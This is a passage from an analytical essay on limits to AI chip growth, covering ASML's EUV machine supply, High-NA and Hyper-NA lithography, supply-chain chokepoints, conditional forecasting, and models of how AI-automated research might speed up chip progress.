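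Even this plan falls far short of growth in AI computing. If AI computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the AI chips sold in 2030 would have about 98 times the total computing power of those sold in 2025. If ASML kept delivering 110 machines a year after 2028, the number in factories would grow only about 2.7-fold. AI companies could also take over capacity from phones and personal computers. Raising their share of advanced chips from 12% to 60% would contribute a factor of five. The remaining factor of seven would require computing power per exposure and exposures per machine to improve by a combined 48% a year.

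That is possible but difficult. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that AI chips have improved by 36% a year on 16-bit numbers, partly by using more silicon. ASML's roadmap increases wafers per hour by only about 5% a year. Patel also thinks phone and computer makers have little capacity left to give up, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure of 12%. Even if Epoch AI is right, AI's share can grow fivefold only once. The trend might last until 2030 and then slow sharply, even without any failure at ASML.

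### Why ASML can't simply build more

Customers would buy more EUV machines if they could. The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA* reported in September 2026 that standard EUV machines were almost sold out through 2027. By October, customers were trying to secure orders as far ahead as 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*).

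Price is a minor part of the problem. By Patel's figures, three and a half machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt of computing they supply each year costs about $50 billion. Doubling the price of the machines would add less than 3% to the cost of a gigawatt, even if the buyer wrote them off in a single year. Patel said ASML had never raised prices faster than it improved the machines. Four months later, *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC* (Shilov, 2026) reported planned increases that could cost TSMC billions, which would affect its profits but hardly slow AI.

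Output grows slowly because the parts require specialists, who take years to train. The light source comes from San Diego, and the stage that moves the mask comes from Connecticut. The optics come from Zeiss in Germany, where Patel guesses that fewer than 1,000 people work on them.

Suppliers also doubt that demand will last. They have lived through several booms and crashes, and a company that expands before a crash is left with an empty factory. According to Patel, AI companies ask for a certain amount, Nvidia plans for slightly less, and each supplier further down the chain cuts the figure again, sometimes by half. The 1990s roadmap, by contrast, encouraged suppliers to rely on one another. A forecast of fast growth can now fail simply because too few suppliers believe it.

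### Who will use High-NA, and what comes after it

Tom's Hardware reports that ASML plans to increase the output of its standard machines from about 220 wafers an hour to 330 by 2032 or 2033, and that of its High-NA machines from 175 to 210 over the same period.

Chipmakers have made different decisions about High-NA, and Intel was the first to adopt it. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced in July that Intel was using High-NA on certain layers of some processors it sells. Intel can print the same layers on standard machines with the same yield, so High-NA has so far given it extra output and experience but not denser chips.

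In July 2026, TSMC still considered High-NA too expensive and unnecessary in the near term, according to Lapedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*. In September, ASML and TSMC (2026) announced that TSMC would use it in volume production from 2030. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to use it for memory from 2028, while Micron has ordered machines without naming a date.

Memory makers can move to High-NA sooner partly because their chips are smaller. High-NA optics shrink the mask's image eightfold in one direction instead of fourfold, so with today's masks each exposure covers only half the usual area. A memory chip fits easily in that space, but the largest AI processors need the full area, so a factory has to print each fine layer in two halves and join them. Printing in halves cuts the throughput of the High-NA machine due in 2027 or 2028 from 190 wafers an hour to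 160. ASML and TSMC want to solve this with masks twice as wide, and plan a trial line by 2031 and production by 2033.

The step after High-NA would be an aperture of 0.75, which ASML calls Hyper-NA and is still studying. Density rises with the square of the aperture, so each step has a rough value in years of Moore's law:

| Step | Gain in density | Worth at one doubling every two years | Price of a machine |
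|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EUV to High-NA (0.33 to 0.55) | 2.8-fold | 3.0 years | about $380 million |
| High-NA to Hyper-NA (0.55 to 0.75) | 1.9-fold | 1.8 years | about $720 million |

Hyper-NA would therefore cost almost twice as much for less than one doubling. Its light arrives at such steep angles that it loses contrast unless the machine filters some of it out, which wastes photons. The resist also has to be even thinner, and electrons that the light knocks loose in it blur the pattern by about 2 nanometres, however sharp the image is.

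A shorter wavelength would not remove that blur. Researchers have studied light of about 6.7 nanometres, half the wavelength of EUV, but the best mirrors reflect only around 60% of it. After eleven reflections, less than 0.4% of the light would be left, compared with 2% for EUV. The same dose would also contain half as many photons, so the edges of the pattern would be rougher. ASML's roadmap does not include a machine that uses this wavelength. Further progress in density may well have to come from stacking transistors on top of each other, which needs more processing steps for each chip.

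### Where the supply could break

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Branwen compares the chip industry to a bow tie, in which many kinds of research and materials pass through a few factories to become countless products. He asks whether governments could delay the computer emulation of brains by restricting chips, and concludes that the factories are the place to do it because they are too big to hide or replace quickly. Without them, he argues, chip research would be "sterile", because people could make new designs only by hand in small numbers.

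The supply chain is now even narrower at two points, since ASML alone makes the EUV machines and TSMC makes almost all AI chips, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* notes. Losing ASML would have quite different effects from losing TSMC. If ASML stopped delivering machines, chipmakers could continue production at about its current level with the machines they own, as long as someone maintained them. Production would then grow only as fast as engineers got more out of those machines. If ASML delivered nothing after 2026, there would be about 340 machines in 2030 instead of about 750.

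Losing TSMC's factories would cut output almost at once. Factories finish the logic chips about 16 weeks before the complete AI chips ship, so deliveries would start to dwindle within months. Other companies would need two to three years to build new factories, and would then have to wait for EUV machines.

A forecaster can't estimate the probability of either event from the curve, because its smooth record comes from years in which neither happened. A war over Taiwan, for example, would differ in kind, not just in size, from the yearly shocks in Farmer and Lafond's error formula.

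### Writing the conditions into a forecast

Forecasters can state that a forecast depends on funding, demand and supply, and give a separate result for each way it could fail. They first need to define what would count as the forecast coming true. Low and colleagues criticise a prediction that China would have "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030, because that label would have fitted ASML's own machines from 2006 to 2019. "Computing power will keep growing exponentially" is also too vague. A better forecast would specify how the total computing power of AI chips sold in 2030 will compare with that of AI chips sold in 2025.

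The next task is to state the conditions in a form that someone can check before 2030. Using the trends above, a forecast might look like this:

| What happens to the conditions | Increase in computing power sold, 2025 to 2030 |
|---|---|
| Spending grows 1.7-fold a year and price-performance 1.5-fold, and supply keeps up | about 98-fold |
| Price-performance stops improving, but spending keeps growing | about 13-fold |
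| Spending stays at its 2025 level, but price-performance keeps improving | about 7-fold |

The third row probably overstates how much the chips' price-performance would improve. Nvidia and its suppliers pay for new designs out of their sales, so it would improve more slowly if sales stopped growing.

Funding looks like the condition most likely to fail first. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that this was growing 4-fold a year. Two more years at that rate would raise its spending from nearly $40 billion a year to about $640 billion, more than three times what the world spent on AI chips in 2025. A single company can grow faster than the market for a while by renting computing power that others now use, but the market as a whole can't grow that way.

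Demand is a separate condition because investors can pay for chips before customers do. A forecaster could watch AI companies' revenue and lower the forecast if spending on chips keeps rising for several years while revenue does not.

ASML announces its capacity and chipmakers announce their factories years in advance, which helps in forecasting supply. An analyst quoted by Lapedus expects TSMC's investment to rise from between $56 billion and $60 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in 2028. That is about 30% a year, well below the 1.7-fold growth in spending on AI chips. The first row of the table therefore assumes that AI takes a growing share of TSMC's output.

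Finally, the forecast needs a probability that its conditions hold. Suppose funding, demand and supply each have an 80% chance of holding until 2030. If they were independent, the chance that all three hold would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. But if demand collapsed, investors would withdraw and chipmakers would cancel orders, so the conditions tend to fail together. The chance that all three hold is therefore between 51% and 80%. Because several conditions would tend to fail at once, a failed forecast will probably be wrong by a lot.

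## If AI systems do the research

Chipmakers have kept up the pace of progress by paying for more and more researchers, who take decades to raise and train. But a company can copy an AI system as soon as it has a computer to run the copy on. If AI systems could do the researchers' work, research effort could grow as fast as the supply of computing power, and better chips would speed up research on the next generation of chips.

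### Engineers who run on their own chips

In the 2008 blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, part of a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines that Intel's engineers are software running on the chips they design. Suppose human engineers double the speed of chips in 18 months. The simulated engineers now run twice as fast, so they need only 9 months for the next doubling and 4.5 for the one after. If this pattern continued, the intervals would add up to 36 months, at which point the speed would be infinite.

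The same argument can be written as two equations. Let t be calendar time and y the working time the engineers have experienced, both in suitable units, and suppose chip speed is e^y.

- **Human engineers:** y = t, so speed grows as e^t, which is Moore's law.
- **Simulated engineers:** y grows at the speed of the chips, so dy/dt = e^y. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), which becomes infinite when t reaches the constant C.

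Both versions fit the past equally well, because human engineers have always experienced one year per calendar year.

No computer can be infinitely fast, and Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". He meant it to show that the pace of progress depends on the engineers and not on the passage of time. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recalls asking Ray Kurzweil why a chart of Moore's law kept its usual slope even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil answered that the law would keep going because of superintelligent machines. For that to be right, chips would have to get harder to improve at exactly the rate that their designers got better at improving them.

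Yudkowsky's arithmetic ignores the growth in research effort behind the historical trend. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, each doubling of transistor counts took about 14% more effort than the last. With that correction, the intervals become 18, 10, 6 months and so on, which add up to about 42 months instead of 36. They would stop shrinking only if each doubling took at least twice as much effort as the one before. The decline in chip research productivity that economists have measured is therefore far too small to prevent the runaway. Yudkowsky's more doubtful assumption is that the simulated engineers would have equally fast robots, instruments, investors and customers.

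### Objections from Hanson and others

Hanson called the model "extremely stark" and said it left out elements that even the simplest growth models usually include. He preferred to forecast from similar past events. He counted four earlier jumps in the growth rate, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and expected the next jump to cut the economy's doubling time to between a week and a month.

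Yudkowsky replied that everyone who forecasts this way picks a different set of past events, and that nobody can say which set is right. He also appealed to the economist Robert Lucas, who had warned that a statistical pattern observed under one policy may break down under another. Lucas's warning is close to Woodward's test of whether a relation survives an intervention, and it is a good reason not to extend Moore's law unchanged into a world of AI researchers. But we can't use it to estimate how much faster chips would improve.

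A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy predicts that machine intelligence will grow exponentially but no faster, and calls Moore's law the best historical analogy. The analogy is weak for a case where AI systems do the research, because the people behind Moore's law never got faster at their work.

Others pointed out that chip engineers already use computers, so Moore's law already includes some feedback, with better chips powering better design tools. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan et al., 2026) gives the same example. Decades of this feedback have not made transistor counts grow faster. Yudkowsky thought this feedback was weak, and guessed that computers from ten years in the future would shorten Intel's 18 months to perhaps 17.

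A commenter called Jed, who had worked at Intel, thought this was far too low for chip design. Engineers simulate a design many times before making it, and Jed estimated that such computers would let them finish designs hundreds of times faster. But developing the manufacturing process, which determines how many transistors fit on a chip, takes a lot of physical experimentation. Jed wrote that "much of that wouldn't go faster" and assumed that faster computers would not help there at all. This is one former employee's judgement, but it suggests that AI researchers would speed up chip design much more than the development of manufacturing processes.

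### What later models assume about hardware research

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) replaces the fixed hardware trend in Cotra's forecast with a model in which each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research yields about five doublings of price-performance. In Bloom and colleagues' data, transistor counts likewise grew about five times as fast as research effort.

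Cumulative spending responds slowly to a change in budgets. It had been growing by about 5% a year, which implies that price-performance grows by about 25% a year. Davidson calculates that if annual budgets suddenly start growing by 17% a year, cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach a growth rate of even 10% a year.

In the model, AI systems take over a share of research tasks. If they take over half, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Companies can also run many more AI systems on the automated tasks than they had people doing them, which raises output further, to at most eight times the original level. In general, if AI systems take over a share x of the tasks, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − x)³ times the original level. The exponent reflects Davidson's guess about how much the remaining tasks limit output.

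Some tasks need machines and equipment, which neither people nor AI systems can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour with no extra equipment would make hardware research about 100 times as fast. In the median simulation, AI takes about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. Some of the inputs now look dated. For example, Davidson expected world spending on computing to double about every three years once companies recognised AI's potential, but spending on AI chips alone tripled in 2024.

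In 2025 the research organisation Forethought distinguished three kinds of feedback:

- **Software:** AI systems write better AI programs, which run on existing chips.
- **Chip design:** AI systems design better chips, which factories then have to make.
- **Chip production:** AI systems and robots build more factories and equipment.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that sceptics focus on hardware, although AI could become dramatically more capable through software alone. This argument doesn't depend on the returns to hardware research, so it could be right even if chips kept improving at their usual pace. For AI to speed up its own progress through chip design, design research would need to have high returns, and for it to do so through chip production, construction would also need to become faster.

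*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest model, in which progress in one sector helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, but this condition is hard to meet for chips because it requires automating the running of experiments and the building of machines.

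### Ten times the research effort

The model behind the frozen-budget forecast can also show what a sudden increase would do. Suppose AI systems raise research effort on chips tenfold overnight and effort then stays at that level. Growth equals research productivity times effort, so transistor counts at first grow ten times as fast and double every two and a half months. But the industry now also gets through the easier improvements ten times as fast, so productivity falls faster too. Starting from 35% a year, the growth rate after t years is:

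**g = 3.5 / (1 + 0.68 × t)**

| Time since the jump | Growth rate compared with 35% a year | Doubling time | Total increase in transistors | Time the usual trend would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | 2.4 months | – | – |
| 1 year | 6 times | 4 months | 14-fold | 8 years |
| 2 years | 4.2 times | 5.6 months | 83-fold | 13 years |
| 5 years | 2.3 times | 10 months | about 2,000-fold | 22 years |
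| 13 years | about the same | 2 years | about 130,000-fold | 34 years |

The growth rate returns to normal after about 13 years, though the industry keeps the lead it gained. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the rate never falls back, because effort keeps rising as the chips get faster.

Physical limits would interrupt this well before year 13. On a flat chip, 83 times the density requires dimensions about nine times smaller. A wire 14 nanometres wide today would shrink to about 1.5 nanometres, only a handful of atoms across.

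If researchers partly duplicate one another's work (λ = 0.75), having ten times as many would raise the growth rate only 5.6-fold at first. Making researchers ten times as fast may be better than adding more of them. Yudkowsky notes that Intel never doubled its research staff to get new generations twice as fast, presumably because many discoveries have to build on earlier ones.

A bigger problem is what "effort" means. Bloom and colleagues' measure includes spending on laboratory equipment, so ten times the effort also means ten times the equipment. If a company adds a million AI researchers but no cleanrooms, test wafers or lithography machines, its effort by this measure grows much less than its number of researchers.

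### Work that takes time however fast people think

Yudkowsky suggests judging what limits a field by whether its facilities close at night. Laboratories that close so that researchers can sleep are limited mainly by the researchers. Telescopes and particle accelerators run around the clock, so astronomers who worked faster would mostly spend longer waiting for telescope time.

By this test, people limit chip design, while machines limit chip manufacturing. By 2021 the light sources in EUV machines were available 92% of the time, and factories run day and night. A wafer of advanced chips typically takes around three months to process. If engineers spend one month planning a change and three months waiting for the finished chips, a round takes four months. Thinking ten times as fast cuts that to 3.1 months, so they learn only about 1.3 times as quickly. They can learn faster by testing several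 variants at once or processing only a few layers, but each test still uses machine time.

Some tests take as long as the lifetime they measure. Around 2016, chipmakers wanted the collector mirror in an EUV source to last a year. Engineers can deliberately wear out a mirror faster, but only a year of normal use shows directly that it lasts that long.

Suppliers are another constraint. TechSpot's *ASML says AI's effect on chipmaking will unfold* (2026) counts about 200 main suppliers for ASML's EUV machines and about 2,000 companies in the wider supply chain. A new supplier has to build samples for ASML to test. A new chip factory takes two to three years to build.

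Yudkowsky answers that companies would invest in faster instruments if slow ones became the limit, but he concedes that building them also takes time. He also thought that a superintelligent system could find shortcuts. For example, if it could predict protein structures by thought alone, molecular factories might follow very soon. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted most protein structures well since 2020, but no such factories have appeared. Yudkowsky had a far more capable system in mind, but AlphaFold also shows how much thinking relies on earlier physical work, since DeepMind trained it on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

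### How much of the EUV delay was waiting?

The 33 years from Hiroo Kinoshita's first EUV image to the first phone with an EUV-made chip include both thinking and waiting:

| Period | What mainly held EUV up | Would more research labour have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–1997 | Small teams, doubtful reviewers and lost funding | Yes, if someone had paid for equipment too |
| 1997–2001 | Designing and assembling the American prototype | Partly |
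| 2001–2010 | Modest teams, because DUV still worked | Yes, between one test machine and the next |
| 2010–2017 | A light source that was too weak | Partly |
| 2017–2019 | Equipping factories and making the first products | Hardly |

Engineers built five main rounds of extreme-ultraviolet hardware: the prototype of 2001, ASML's test machines of 2006, the preproduction machine of 2010, the production machine of 2013 and the 250-watt source of 2017. If each round needed one to two years of building and testing that more thought could not have shortened, the five rounds account for 5 to 10 years of waiting. That range seems reasonable, because a single mirror takes months to make, and TRUMPF and ASML needed nine months to turn one laser module from a prototype into a product. Adding the last two years gives a rough estimate of 7 to 12 years of waiting.

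The other 21 to 26 years went to research, persuasion and periods when EUV was a low priority. If all of that had gone ten times as fast, EUV would have taken about 10 to 14 years instead of 33. Even if it had taken no time, EUV would have been developed only about three to five times as fast.

This estimate is far below Davidson's factor of 100, though Davidson's figure also covers chip design, where experiments are cheaper. The estimate could be too low, because better researchers might have needed fewer rounds and could have saved years, for example by choosing tin plasma as the light source sooner. It could also be too high. When ASML's team got stuck at 80 watts, it spent a year finding out how its light source behaved, and much of that "thinking" consisted of running and measuring the source. AI researchers also wouldn't have helped much in 1996, when the problem was that Congress would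 not fund the work.

### AI in chip design and toolmaking

AI is already changing chip design. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) surveys the AI agents sold by Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the three companies that dominate chip design software. The gains are largest in writing and checking the code that describes a chip's logic:

| Company | Reported gain | Work it covers |
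|---|---|---|
| Cadence | More than 40-fold, from five weeks to under a day | One round of checking the code |
| Synopsys | Up to 50-fold | Time to checked code, compared with its own older method |
| Synopsys | 2-fold, up to 5-fold in some cases | From specification to checked code, normally four to six months for a team |
| Fujitsu | 10% to 30% | Productivity in writing the code |
| Empyrean | From four weeks to one | One layout task |

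All these figures come from the companies that sell the tools or from their customers, and the baselines differ. Still, the reported gains tend to shrink as the task gets broader. If agents did half of a project 50 times as fast and the rest took as long as before, the whole project would go about twice as fast, which is the speedup Synopsys reports for the longer process.

Gains are harder to find in physical layout, the stage when engineers decide where the transistors and wires go. A single run of the software can take days or weeks, and an agent has to wait for the results too. This partly supports Jed's 2008 expectation, since simulation still limits how fast the work goes and faster computers would help.

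Better chip designs matter even if transistors stop shrinking, as Nvidia's move from the H100 to Blackwell showed. AI agents could therefore raise price-performance without extending Moore's law.

AI systems are also moving closer to manufacturing. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) describes seven agents due for general release by the end of 2026, including agents for mask synthesis and for simulating manufacturing processes. Mask synthesis means working out how to distort the pattern on a mask so that it prints correctly after the light has blurred it. Faster calculation shortens the wait for a new mask design, but a factory still has to make the mask, inspect it and expose test wafers with it.

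ASML plans to use AI inside its machines. *ASML looks beyond EUV, plans new tools for larger chips* (Jacobs) reports that the company's technology chief, Marco Pieters, expects AI to speed up control algorithms and inspection. The machines already collect detailed optical data on every wafer, and better analysis could reduce downtime and raise yields. The gain from reducing downtime alone is small. If a machine is available 92% of the time, eliminating every stoppage would raise its output by less than 9%.

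ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in September 2026 that AI's effect on "society and industry" in general would take 10 to 15 years. TechSpot's headline applied this to chipmaking, but his estimate was not an ASML forecast of how soon AI will speed up the development of lithography machines.

### Faster software research

Much of the evidence that AI speeds up research concerns software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has assessed how much AI research and development was accelerating at Anthropic in October 2026, but that research is about AI models, not chips.

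Even in software, faster coding does not speed up everything. Readers discussing a post by Thomas Kwa of METR considered a researcher who spends half the time on work other than coding. If that half can't go faster and the code depends on it, even instant coding can at most double the researcher's output. Chan et al. add that researchers need computing power for their experiments, so a shortage of chips could also slow software progress.

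A speed-up in software research is therefore not direct evidence of how fast lithography is improving. A software team can test an idea on computers it already has, often within hours, while a lithography team may have to wait months for a mirror. But AI systems that speed up programming could also help with the parts of hardware research that resemble it, such as simulation, control code and the code that describes a chip's logic.

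Faster software progress could also increase funding for hardware. If better AI systems earn more, their owners can buy more chips, and chipmakers can pay for more research and equipment. Higher output funds research in the same way in Davidson and colleagues' model. But the additional EUV machines would take time to arrive, because even ASML's current expansion plans, which already reflect the AI boom, raise its EUV capacity by only about 30% a year.
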